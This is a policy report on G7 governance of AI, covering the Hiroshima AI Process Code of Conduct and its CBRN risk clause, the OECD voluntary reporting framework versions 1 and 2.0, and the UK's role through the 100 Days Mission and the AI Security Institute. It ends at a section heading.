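# The G7 and the governance of AI, with the UK's role on AI and biosecurity

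## How the G7 works and what it can decide

The Group of Seven (G7) is an informal group of rich democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part. The leaders hold a summit each year, and their ministers and officials meet in between to agree common positions on the economy, security and, more recently, technology. In 2023 the group began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary Code of Conduct for developers of advanced AI. The UK has pressed the group to do more about biological threats, including those that AI may worsen.

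Six countries held the first summit at Rambouillet, near Paris, in 1975, after the first oil crisis. Canada joined a year later, and the European Commission began to attend in 1977. Russia joined in 1998, making the group the G8, but the other members excluded it in 2014 over its annexation of Crimea. China has never been a member. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G7 Do?* puts the seven countries' combined output at about $55 trillion in 2025, or some 45 per cent of the world economy.

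The G7 is not based on a treaty. According to the French foreign ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025), it has no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members. It has no budget of its own, and the country in the chair provides the resources for the year. A government that ignores a G7 text it has signed breaks a political promise but no law, and the G7 has no inspectors to check compliance and no court to hear complaints.

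### The presidency and the rule of consensus

The G7 has no permanent staff, so a great deal depends on the presidency, which one member holds for each calendar year. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada and the G7* lists the order as France, United States, United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, Italy, Canada. The order then repeats, and the EU is not part of it. France holds the presidency in 2026 and the United States in 2027, so the UK's next turn should come in 2028.

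The presidency sets the priorities, hosts the summit, and chooses which ministers to convene and which outsiders to invite. A subject can therefore lose priority when the presidency changes, even if no member votes against it. Canada convened labour ministers in 2025, but France left labour out of its seven ministerial tracks for 2026 (foreign affairs, development, trade, finance, digital, environment and home affairs), which had almost 60 working groups of officials beneath them. The G7's focus on AI has also changed with the presidency. Japan started the Hiroshima Process, Italy spent 2024 getting companies to apply the Code of Conduct, and the leaders' statement under Canada in 2025 dealt mainly with helping businesses, especially small ones, adopt AI.

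The working groups sit below the sherpas, the leaders' personal envoys, who prepare the summit and negotiate its texts. France's sherpa is the president's diplomatic adviser. The G7 works by consensus, so the sherpas haggle over wording, and one determined member can keep a sentence out. Occasionally the other members work around an objection. In 2017, when Donald Trump would not commit the United States to the Paris climate agreement, they took the unusual step of singling out the United States in the final text.

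For decades the main product of a summit was the communiqué, a single long declaration by all the leaders. The one from Apulia, Italy, in June 2024 ran to 19,795 words in 268 paragraphs, almost double the earlier average, according to the G7 Research Group, a University of Toronto team that tracks the summits. The leaders failed to produce a joint communiqué in 2025 and again in 2026, and issued separate statements on single subjects instead. The Council on Foreign Relations sees this as a sign of deepening divisions. The change also makes it harder to get a subject included. A long communiqué has room for a line on almost anything, but a few short statements leave a subject out unless the chair or another member pushes for it.

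### One sentence on its way through the G7

One case shows how an official's draft can lead to government action. In March 2024 the digital ministers met in Verona and Trento under Italy's presidency. In the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024), they looked forward to "the development of mechanisms to monitor the application of the Code of Conduct" for organisations that commit to it voluntarily. An annex said the purpose was to foster accountability and find out what effect the Code was having.

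The job of building the mechanism went to the Digital and Tech Working Group, the officials who serve the ministers. They turned to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris with a permanent staff, which the G7 lacks. The OECD began to draft a questionnaire for companies. The working group oversaw the draft, and experts from business, universities and civil society commented on it.

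In the Apulia communiqué in June 2024, G7 leaders reaffirmed their commitment to a reporting framework and promised to "develop a brand to support the implementation" of the Code. The G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) records that 20 organisations from ten countries tested the draft framework between July and September, and that G7 members received the results on 18 September. Ministers considered the findings at Cernobbio on 15 October and resolved to finish the framework by the end of the year. Officials finished it on 23 December, according to the Italian G7 Presidency's *G7 Digital & Tech Working Group Finalizes Reporting Framework* (2024). The OECD opened the questionnaire to companies in February 2025.

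The ministers wanted to monitor how organisations apply the Code. About eleven months later, officials had finished a milder version, a set of structured questions that organisations can choose to answer about themselves. The French foreign ministry describes the Apulia decision as a mechanism "to certify AI actors" that apply the Code successfully, but certification implies that somebody checks, and the leaders had promised only a brand.

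The last stage, national law, was not used because the ministers had addressed their sentence to volunteers. Requiring developers to report would have taken a separate statute in each country and legislation in the EU, and the G7's procedure could not have compelled members to pass either. The ministers allowed for this at Trento, recognising that "policy instruments" for safe AI might vary between members.

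A G7 text may encourage the UK to legislate on AI and biology, or help ministers justify doing so, but Parliament has to pass the law. In the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report published that July, ministers promised to scope options for a law that would, among other things, reduce the dual-use risks of AI-enabled biology, "as soon as parliamentary time allows". Keir Starmer's government, which published the report, ended in 2026.

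### The digital channel and the weapons channel

Two sets of officials matter for AI and biological weapons, and they answer to different ministers.

The first is the digital channel, which carried the sentence about the Code. It consists of the digital and technology ministers and their working group, supported by the OECD. They deal largely with companies, and their aims are as much economic as protective. When the G7 industry, digital and technology ministers met in Montréal in December 2025, they made commitments under four headings: AI for growth, quantum technologies, a resilient and competitive digital economy, and the security of supply chains.

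The second channel deals with weapons of mass destruction and has two parts that are easy to confuse. One is the Non-Proliferation Directors Group, in which teams of senior diplomats, one from each member, coordinate policy. The annual statement that the G7 Non-Proliferation Directors Group (2025) issued from Ottawa in August 2025 covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, outer space, and export controls, which are national rules on what firms may sell abroad. Nuclear matters take up most of the group's texts, and SpaceWar, a defence news site, describes the directors as leading their countries' work on limiting the spread of nuclear arms.

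The Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction, which is unrelated to the Global Partnership on AI, funds projects. The leaders founded it at Kananaskis, Canada, in 2002, when the group was still the G8. According to the Mulroney Institute, a Canadian centre, it began as a ten-year, $20 billion programme aimed mainly at Russia and other former Soviet countries, and has since delivered over $25 billion. It now has 31 members and works in every region of the world. The G7 presidency leads it. According to the Global Partnership's *How We Work*, the partners meet twice a year to review threats and projects, and four sub-groups of experts maintain contact between meetings.

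One of those sub-groups deals with biology. The Global Partnership's *Biological Security* lists the sub-group's aims, which include securing and accounting for dangerous materials, improving the ability to detect and respond to an attack, and strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BTWC), the treaty that bans biological weapons. The sub-group has also started a joint programme against biological threats in Africa. Like the G7's other initiatives, the Partnership relies on voluntary contributions. Each country commits its own money and expertise, and members use the meetings to coordinate the results.

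### Where AI and biology meet

Four terms are needed to see why the division between the channels causes trouble.

A *dual-use technology* can be used for peaceful purposes and also for weapons or other serious harm. Made-to-order DNA is an example, because a laboratory can order a stretch of genetic code to develop a vaccine, and somebody else could order one to rebuild part of a dangerous virus.

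*Biosecurity* means measures against the deliberate misuse of biology, such as locking dangerous microbes in a freezer and checking who holds the key. The UK government uses a broader term, "biological security", which also covers natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents. A British programme with that title may therefore deal more with bird flu than with terrorism.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the current flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. These parameters are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its behaviour. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is an example. The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded or force them to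 keep its safeguards. A frontier model can also be open-weight.

The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), which announced a new British research body, says that increasingly capable AI systems "could lower barriers to harmful activity" in biology, while also speeding up the search for vaccines and treatments. How much those barriers have fallen is disputed. But suppose that a frontier model gives an untrained person competent help in growing a pathogen. The digital channel handles the model and its safeguards, and deals with the developer through a voluntary questionnaire. The weapons channel handles the pathogen, the equipment and the intent to harm, usually through treaties, export controls and projects abroad. Neither channel is responsible for the whole problem. If the model is open-weight, there may be no developer able to intervene.

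People inside the weapons channel have complained of this themselves. In June 2025 Canada, as president of the Global Partnership, helped convene a workshop at Wilton Park, a conference centre attached to the British foreign ministry. The workshop brought together arms-control specialists and technologists from fields such as AI and synthetic biology. The summary in Wilton Park's *The Good, the Bad, and the Actionable* (2025) calls existing efforts on weapons-relevant technologies "often siloed" and says little had yet been done to develop effective programmes in response.

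Two months later the G7 Non-Proliferation Directors Group did put AI and biotechnology into one paragraph, in a list with drones, quantum computing and robotics. The directors promised expert-level work on biosecurity and continued coordination of export controls. They did not say what should happen when one technology on the list makes another more dangerous. Their next published text, from April (G7 Non-Proliferation Directors Group, 2026), has nothing on AI or biology. They wrote it for a conference on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty that opened a few days later, so we can conclude little from the omission.

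The agenda for the leaders' summit at Evian in June 2026 is somewhat better evidence. *2026 Evian Summit Goals Set* (Goheen and Van Nieuwstadt, 2026) lists the goals that the G7 Research Group's analysts drew from the French agenda and from earlier commitments. One of the five goals under "digital economy" is closer cooperation on assessing and reducing AI risks. The five under "non-proliferation" deal with nuclear weapons, arms control and access to peaceful nuclear technology. None of the ten connects AI with biology. This is an outside reading of the agenda, and officials may well discuss in private what they leave out of public texts. The gap may also be closing, as the UK government says it has proposed and established a G7 working group on bioweapons risks, whose remit includes advances in technology.

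People who accept this description of the G7 still disagree about what it should do. Some think a small group of allies is the right place to write voluntary standards for AI companies, because a few similar members can agree more easily. Others would make the G7 a security group that controls access to the strongest models. A forerunner of this idea is the "trusted partners" scheme, which the leaders discussed at Evian as a way to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). A third group would move the work to wider bodies, arguing that a club without China and the other emerging powers cannot settle rules for a technology that those countries also build and use.

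## The Hiroshima AI Process: its text and its reporting system

Supporters of voluntary standards can point to a set that the G7 has already written. The Hiroshima Process began over lunch on 19 May 2023, at the leaders' summit in Hiroshima, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Japan's Cabinet Office in *Ｇ７広島サミット* ("G7 Hiroshima Summit", 2023), the session lasted about 80 minutes and also covered the world economy and trade. The leaders agreed that their ministers should start discussing generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and report back within the year.

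The leaders suggested some topics in the next day's communiqué: governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and other foreign manipulation of information, and responsible use. They did not list weapons. Ministers were to act through a G7 working group, together with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body that runs joint AI projects.

The OECD first sent the member governments a questionnaire about their concerns, and published the results on 7 September in *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). In its ministers' statement of the same day, the G7 (2023) named transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and security and safety among the main concerns. The ministers also listed ten draft principles for developers. The first, which again did not mention weapons, was to take appropriate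 safety measures and "consider societal risks prior to deployment".

The concern with weapons probably came from Washington. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by several AI companies. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promise to examine how new models could "lower barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use", and the administration promises to work with allies on an international code of conduct. Nearly the same phrase appeared in the G7's Code three months later. In *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, the American developer Inflection AI also described the Code as building on the July commitments.

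On 30 October 2023 the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed the Code of Conduct and a shorter set of Guiding Principles. On 1 December the digital ministers put these together with the earlier work as the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework. As the G7 (2023) set it out that day, it has four parts:

- the OECD's report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI
- the Guiding Principles
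- the Code of Conduct
- joint projects, such as a Global Challenge to test ways of countering disinformation

The Code uses each of the 11 principles for developers as the heading of an action and adds a few paragraphs of detail. In December the ministers extended the principles to everyone who builds, supplies or uses advanced AI, "when and as relevant and appropriate", and added a twelfth, on improving digital literacy and sharing information about new risks.

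### The 11 actions

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is eight pages of voluntary guidance for organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems". It does not define these systems by computing power, capability or any other measure. Companies, universities, charities and public bodies may endorse it. Under the code, they should do more where the risk is greater, and each country may implement its actions in its own way.

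Most of the detail is about work before release. Developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks (Action 1), and adopt and disclose a risk-management policy that their staff know how to follow (Action 5). They should protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) against hackers and disloyal employees (Action 6). Where technically feasible, they should build in watermarks or similar marks so people can recognise AI-generated content (Action 7). Action 11, which covers data quality, privacy and copyright, was not among the ten principles in the September draft.

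Under Action 3, the developer should publish a report with every significant new release and keep that report up to date. The report should cover what the system can and cannot do, how it performed in safety evaluations, and the results of *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm.

Only Action 2 is wholly about what happens after release. Under it, developers should watch for misuse, incidents and newly found weaknesses, and deal with them. The wording is gentler for the practical steps, with organisations only "encouraged" to keep records of incidents or to pay outsiders who report faults.

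The remaining four actions concern the industry and society. Under Action 4, developers should share safety information with each other, governments and researchers, including reports of "dangerous intended or unintended capabilities" and of attempts to get round safeguards. Action 8 is about investing in safety research, and Action 10 is about technical standards. Action 9 encourages work on problems such as climate change and global health, and reads more like a statement of AI's purpose than a safeguard.

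Open-weight models fit this scheme badly. Action 6 is meant to prevent "unsanctioned release" of the weights, so a developer that chooses to publish them does not breach it. Action 2 loses most of its effect once other people have copies of the model. In December 2023 the ministers added that users of open-source advanced AI "are not exempt" from the relevant principles, but someone who intends to misuse a downloaded model is unlikely to follow them.

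### What the CBRN clause covers and what it omits

Action 1 lists seven kinds of risk that developers should consider when they design their tests, and the first is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Organisations "commit to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate". The G7 gives the example that advanced AI can "lower barriers to entry, including for non-state actors", to developing, designing, acquiring or using weapons. Non-state actors are terrorist groups, criminals and individuals working alone. The word "including" means the clause also covers help to a government's weapons programme.

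The G7 text broadens the American wording in some ways and weakens it in others. It adds nuclear weapons and non-state actors. It also covers the whole life of a system, whereas the July commitments, where they mentioned particular models, covered only those more powerful than anything then on the market. But the companies had promised the White House to give these risks "significant attention". The G7 text drops "significant" and adds "as appropriate", which leaves an organisation free to decide that a risk needs no attention in its case.

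The clause sets no threshold for how far a model may lower barriers. A good textbook or a search engine lowers them too, but the clause does not specify whether to compare the model with no help at all, with the internet or with last year's models. Action 1 sets a general standard that systems should not pose "unreasonable risks", while under the preamble organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". The Code defines neither adjective. A substantial risk might well seem reasonable to a developer who expects the model to speed up vaccine research.

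Developers are equally free to choose their tests. They should use a combination of methods, in secure environments and at several points before release, with internal and independent external testing. One company could meet that description with a multiple-choice virology quiz and some red-teaming by a consultant. Another might spend months watching novices attempt laboratory work with and without the model. These tests measure different things, and the second company would know far more about the danger.

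In practice, the developer judges the test results. The external testers should be independent, but nothing in the Code prevents the developer from choosing them, setting their terms and interpreting their findings. No government department or testing institute has a right to see the results. If testing finds a problem, the developer should apply "appropriate mitigation", and it decides what is appropriate. The preamble describes systems that facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks as "not acceptable", which is the nearest the G7 came to a prohibition, but it does not oblige anyone to delay a release.

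Some of this is defensible. The White House text described model evaluation as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and a numerical limit written for the models of October 2023 would probably be useless for those of 2026. The drafters called the Code a living document and expected to revise it. But this defence applies better to thresholds and tests than to the choice of who judges the results, because governments can decide who receives a worrying result before scientists agree on how to measure it.

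### From the Code to a questionnaire

The CBRN clause was dropped while the first questionnaire was being drafted. The OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), the pilot version of July 2024, still included it. That form went through the Code action by action, with the full text of each action above the questions on it. Respondents therefore read the clause on weapons directly above a question about how their organisation identifies "the risks referenced in Action 1". Further questions covered what the organisation regards as an unreasonable risk, which measurements it uses and what their limits are.

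The pilot's 20 participants included AI developers, start-ups, universities and firms that sell compliance and auditing services. According to the G7's list, they came from ten countries, including Israel and Switzerland but not France or Italy, although Italy held the presidency. A task force of 17 organisations also helped to shape the framework. Its members, listed in the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. So some of the companies the G7 wanted to monitor helped to shape the monitoring tool. They knew which questions a developer could sensibly answer, but they also had an interest in keeping the questions easy.

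After the pilot, officials looked for overlaps with other reporting schemes and shortened the text. Version 1, which the OECD launched on 7 February 2025, has 39 questions. They no longer follow the Code action by action, and the OECD arranged them in seven sections:

1. Risk identification and evaluation
2. Risk management and information security
3. Transparency reporting
4. Organisational governance and incident management
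5. Content authentication, such as watermarks
6. Research and investment in safety
7. Human and global interests, such as education and the UN's development goals

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* opens with a question about how a reporting organisation defines and classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks". None of its 39 questions mentions chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so a frontier developer could complete the form without mentioning biology. Many developers did have relevant material, for example in their published safety policies, but they could choose whether to include it.

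*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study of the first round of reports under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), attributes some of the vagueness in the answers to the form itself. Many questions amounted to "does your organisation do X?", and organisations answered with general statements that they did. Respondents were also unsure whether to write about one model or the whole company. There was no page limit or set format, and the reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. That freedom let very different organisations take part but made their answers hard to compare, though comparison was one of the framework's purposes.

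### Who may report and what the OECD checks

An organisation can submit a report if it is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adhered to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, a set of non-binding principles. It has to answer every question, attest that the answers are true to the best of its knowledge, and report again at least every 12 months. The deadline for the first round was in mid-April 2025, and *Reporting Framework*, by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, puts the number of first responses at 19. The OECD has since accepted reports at any time of year.

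The OECD secretariat checks that the organisation submitting a report is based in an eligible country, that it has answered all the questions, and that the links and other supporting materials open. Under its own rules, the secretariat "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". It may request further information that is not for publication, but the rules contain no procedure for testing the organisation's answers against that information. The secretariat then publishes the report in full and adds the organisation's name and logo to a public list, the "HAIP Brand", which the leaders had promised at Apulia. The OECD states in a disclaimer that a place on the list is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the Code.

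The OECD can remove an organisation from the list on four grounds. Three are administrative: the organisation turns out to be based in an ineligible country, goes more than a year without submitting a new report, or ignores a request for more information. The fourth applies if "it is found that" the organisation gave inaccurate information or acted inconsistently with its report. The rules do not specify who makes this finding. The secretariat does not examine the substance of reports, so a journalist, rival, former employee or government would have to discover the problem. Even so, the fourth ground gives the framework some force, because a company can lose its place for not applying a safeguard it has publicly described. The OECD displayed the same rules during the pilot of the second version.

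Participants should also leave out confidential and proprietary data. Besides protecting commercial secrets, this is sensible in biology because a detailed account of how a model helped somebody make a pathogen could itself be dangerous. But it may also keep the most important evidence off the form.

### What changed in version 2.0

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework on 28 May 2026, alongside the digital ministers' meeting in Paris, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries (OECD, 2026). The revision was mainly intended to bring in more participants, especially small and medium-sized firms. According to the press release, it extends the framework "beyond large model developers" to companies that build products on other people's models or use them (OECD, 2026). By the launch, the organisations that had pledged to report included OpenAI, Microsoft, the Paris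 transport operator RATP and a preparatory school.

The new form has 31 numbered questions, fewer than the old one, but many have several parts. It keeps the seven sections. Organisations first state their role as model developer, application developer or deployer (one that puts an AI system into use), and symbols beside each question show which roles it is for. Tick-box lists have replaced many open questions. The form adds items on AI agents (systems that plan and act with some independence) and spaces to name tools from an OECD catalogue. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* estimates that the form takes three to four hours to complete if the organisation has the information to hand.

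Some of this matches what Bogen and colleagues recommended in January, such as a mixture of structured and open questions and clearer guidance for each role. They also wanted organisations to disclose whether outsiders had audited any part of a report, who the auditors were and what they found. Version 2.0 has no such question, though developers can mention outside testing of their models.

The important change for biological risk is in Question 1 of the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*. Organisations can tick a box there if they set "specific dangerous capability thresholds", levels of ability at which a model must have stronger safeguards. CBRN is the first example given, so weapons returned to the form after a gap of more than a year. But the same box also covers cyberattacks, dangerous autonomy and "other capabilities", so a developer with a threshold for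 hacking and none for biology can tick it.

Question 1A is more demanding, because the organisation has to describe how it defines the thresholds at which severe risks may count as "unreasonable" if nobody reduces them. The G7 did not define "unreasonable" in 2023, and the OECD is leaving developers to define it, so each may define it differently. Developers without formal thresholds may describe how they make decisions instead. If enough developers answer carefully, governments could compare the definitions and perhaps agree on one.

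The G7 digital ministers commended the revised framework the day after the launch. They also announced discussions with the OECD and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links national institutes that test AI. These discussions could lead to the shared tests that the Code lacks, but they have not changed the reporting form. CADE's *G7 ministers back AI openness, synthetic content detection, and child online safety*, a summary of the ministers' declaration, notes growing concern about biological threats and other malicious uses of AI. The G7's digital channel had not previously addressed biology.

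### A worked example

Suppose a Canadian developer is six weeks from releasing a frontier model. In its tests, volunteers without laboratory training wrote plans for growing a dangerous virus, and those who used the model did markedly better than those who had only the internet. The result is uncertain, because a good plan does not guarantee success in the laboratory, but it is worrying.

Under the Code, the developer should already have tested the model at several points and documented the results (Action 1). It should now reduce the risk, perhaps by training the model to refuse such requests and by screening conversations for signs of a weapons project. Theft of the weights would also be more dangerous given the finding, so the developer should tighten their security (Action 6). It should share the finding with other developers and "relevant public authorities, as appropriate" (Action 4),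 publish details of its evaluations at release (Action 3), and watch for misuse afterwards (Action 2).

A conscientious company could draw up a decent plan from this list. But a company could also decide that its existing filters are sufficient, release the model on schedule without telling any government, and still claim to have followed the Code. If it also released the weights, the filters would be of little use.

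A dangerous test result does not trigger a report under the Reporting Framework. Reports are annual and describe the organisation as a whole. The OECD may request an extra submission between reports, but it would first have to learn that something had happened. If the developer filed its last report a month before the test, the next one might not be due for eleven months, and the model would be on the market for most of that time.

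The developer then fills in version 2.0. The table lists the questions most relevant to the case, each with two invented answers.

| Question in version 2.0 | An informative answer | A thin answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1A: thresholds for severe risk | "Our limit is substantial help to a novice in producing a known pathogen. A model that reaches it needs stronger safeguards before release." | "We set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Senior staff review severe risks case by case." |
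| 2: testing | Ticks independent red-teaming and confirms that a national AI institute took part | Ticks internal red-teaming |
| 2.A: who decides on release | "The head of safety can block a release, and the product team cannot overrule that decision." | "A committee weighs all relevant evidence." |
| 3: exchanging reports of risks with outsiders | "We pass findings on biological misuse to the government within days." | "We share information with stakeholders as appropriate." |
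| 13: after release | Ticks monitoring and root-cause analysis, and describes the checks for biological misuse | Ticks monitoring |
| 15 and 16: publishing and sharing results | Links to a summary of the biological tests and says who received the full results | Links to a general page on safety |

Both sets of answers are complete, and their links would work. The OECD would publish either report and list the developer under the brand. An attentive reader could still tell the two reports apart, which has some value. A customer might prefer the first company, and a researcher could ask the second why it involved no outside testers.

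The form is about procedures and has no question about whether any of a developer's models has reached a threshold or what the tests found, so even informative answers may leave these out. In Question 1A, developers can choose to give examples of situations in which a model might pose an unreasonable risk. In Question 15 they indicate whether their public documents include summaries of test results, and in Question 16 how they share those results with others. A reader who wants to know about this particular virus test has to follow the links, and the linked documents may not discuss it.

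The secretariat makes its three checks, but no official has the job of judging the answers. OECD analysts later read the reports together to describe common practice, and their next review is due to draw on those that arrived by 1 September 2026. Other readers are whoever takes an interest, including competitors, business customers, academics, campaigners and perhaps civil servants. Bogen and colleagues found that the intended audience was unclear. The rules don't require anyone to send a report to the G7's non-proliferation directors or to a national biosecurity agency, even if it describes a model that could help somebody to make a weapon.

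The framework imposes no consequences on a developer whose answers are poor but true. The developer keeps its logo on the OECD's page and does not have to report again for a year. If someone proves the answers false, the OECD may remove the logo, but it cannot fine the company or halt the release. The model stays on sale unless a government has the legal power to intervene and uses it.

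## What the UK has led on, from vaccines to a bioweapons working group

The OECD publishes what AI developers write about themselves, and no G7 body tests whether it is true. The UK does have an institute that tests frontier models, and its government says it has led international work on biological threats, partly through the G7. These claims of leadership go back to the UK's G7 presidency in 2021. Public records in several countries support the early ones, but only one sentence in a British report supports the most recent, that the UK set up a G7 working group on bioweapons.

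When a government says it led on an issue, it may mean that it proposed an idea first or that other governments acted differently as a result. The second kind of influence matters more and is much harder to show.

### The 2021 presidency and the 100 Days Mission

G7 leaders met at Carbis Bay in Cornwall in June 2021, when most people in the world had yet to receive a COVID-19 vaccine. Scientists had developed the first vaccines in record time. British regulators authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, less than eleven months after Chinese researchers published the virus's genetic sequence. Patrick Vallance, then the UK government's chief scientific adviser, led a group from science, industry and international bodies that drew up a plan to cut that time to 100 days. The plan became the 100 Days Mission. According to Devex, a news site on international development, the G7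 established the mission in 2021 and the G20 endorsed it later that year.

The idea came partly from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for vaccine development, which had adopted a 100-day target for vaccines a few months earlier. The UK used its presidency to make the target a goal of the G7 leaders and to extend it to tests and treatments. Work on it has continued under five later presidencies, so the UK's claim to leadership here is fairly well supported.

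The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) sets out what should exist by day 100:

- accurate rapid tests, approved for use wherever patients are seen
- a first set of treatments with emergency authorisation, ready to deploy
- a vaccine with emergency authorisation, ready for production at scale

The vaccine target is only for factories to be ready to make a vaccine in bulk by day 100, when most people would still be waiting for a dose. The secretariat counts from the day a pandemic threat is declared in one passage, and in another from the day somebody identifies it, which could be weeks earlier. It cares less about the exact starting point than about governments agreeing beforehand what money will be released and what work will begin at that point.

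Nobody can develop a vaccine from nothing in 100 days, so most of the work has to happen before an outbreak. Researchers study the families of viruses most likely to cause a pandemic and take candidate vaccines through early trials. They also develop *platform technologies*, standard methods such as mRNA that they can adapt to a new virus. Little of this depends on where a pathogen came from, so the mission is also a defence against biological weapons. It would probably work less well against a virus altered to evade existing vaccines.

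In the mission's fifth report, from January 2026, the secretariat judged the 100-day target "not yet achievable in many areas". The secretariat tracks research on 13 diseases. In the 2024 financial year, funding for COVID-19 research fell by 18 per cent, to $1.5 billion, and funding for the other diseases fell by 29 per cent, excluding two that the secretariat had just added. Only three vaccine candidates had moved to a later stage of trials since the previous report, one each for Ebola, Rift Valley fever and mpox. Research on H5N1 bird flu received about $50 million, which the secretariat compares with spending on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses before COVID-19.

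Spending on platform technologies rose by $150 million, or 21 per cent. But the US government was the largest funder, and in August 2025 its agency for medical countermeasures cancelled 22 mRNA projects with a listed value of $500 million.

The UK's record since 2021 is mixed. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat names it among the major donors that cut funding for international health and research in 2025. In its July 2026 report, the UK government points to the £606 million a year it gives the National Institute for Health and Care Research. That money supports many kinds of research facilities and staff, and most of it would presumably be needed even without the mission. The government also lists pledges of £1.25 billion to Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, and £850 million to the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, but both are smaller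 than the pledges they replace.

A real test came in May 2026, when the World Health Organization declared an international emergency over Bundibugyo virus disease, a form of Ebola, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The UK government says the response included "urgent calls for vaccine proposals", so evidently no proven vaccine was available. In June the UK offered up to £5 million for research on treatments and rapid tests.

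The mission may also lose its staff, because the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's mandate ends in March 2027. The secretariat has not decided who will keep the annual scorecard after that. In *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026), its press release for the January report, the secretariat called 2026 a decisive year, as France took over the G7. But France had no separate track for health ministers, and some of the work went through a G7 framework on development finance instead. The UK government says this framework includes actions it championed on surge financing, money that governments can release quickly when an emergency begins. The UK has promised to "seek to sustain global commitments" to the mission, and its G20 presidency in 2027 will give it another chance to do so.

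The mission is the clearest case of British leadership inside the G7, but it also shows how little a presidency can guarantee. The leaders adopted a numerical goal, and an independent secretariat measured progress every year, which is more than the Hiroshima Process has. Governments still cut the budgets the goal depended on.

### AI testing, from Bletchley to the network of institutes

The UK's work on AI testing took place mostly outside the G7. Rishi Sunak's government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, two days after the G7 leaders published the Code of Conduct. All seven G7 members attended, along with China, India, Brazil and others. Japan held the G7 presidency but had no special role at the summit. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, a political statement on the risks of frontier AI. The signatories said they were especially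 concerned about misuse in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

On the second day, a smaller group of governments met without China and reached a more practical agreement with leading AI companies that governments should help test models before and after release. Sunak also launched the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a £100 million taskforce the government had set up earlier that year. The government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025.

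AISI fills a gap in the Code of Conduct, which leaves developers to choose their own external testers. A developer that gives AISI early access to a model has an outside tester that it does not pay. Its security-cleared staff can also discuss weapons-related findings that a university could not safely handle. But ministers founded AISI without legal power to demand access to a model or stop a release, so it depends on the companies' consent, much as the Reporting Framework does.

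The United States announced an AI institute in the same week as the UK, so the UK is unlikely to have inspired it. Japan opened an institute in February 2024, Canada in November 2024 and France in early 2025. These countries had seen the British model, and several copied its basic form, a technical body that tests AI but does not regulate it. This is decent evidence of British influence, although American pressure and the speed of AI development would have pushed them in the same direction.

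The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report* (2025) claims that the UK has "driven the international conversation on AI governance" and has worked with companies to develop their own thresholds for chemical and biological misuse. The first claim is too vague to test, but there is some evidence for the second. In May 2024 the UK and South Korea co-hosted a summit in Seoul, where 16 companies, including one from China, promised to define the point at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that point.

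The Code of Conduct contains no promise of this kind. In 2026 the OECD added a question about "dangerous capability thresholds" to the G7's reporting form. Companies had accepted this practice two years earlier at a British and Korean event. The idea therefore reached the G7 from outside, and the UK had helped to draft it.

The international network of institutes has a similar history. The governments at Seoul agreed to connect their testing bodies, and the United States convened the first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. Germany and Italy took part only through the EU. In December 2025 the network took its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The digital ministers'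 plan of May 2026 to hold discussions with the network is the first formal link between its work and the G7's reporting system.

Working outside the G7 suited the UK. The Bletchley summit included China, companies from several regions made promises at Seoul, and the network has members in Africa and South-East Asia. The UK could also set its own timetable, as it was not due to hold the G7 presidency again for years. The disadvantage is that none of this binds the G7, so a later presidency can ignore the network without breaking a G7 commitment.

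### The strategy and its progress reports

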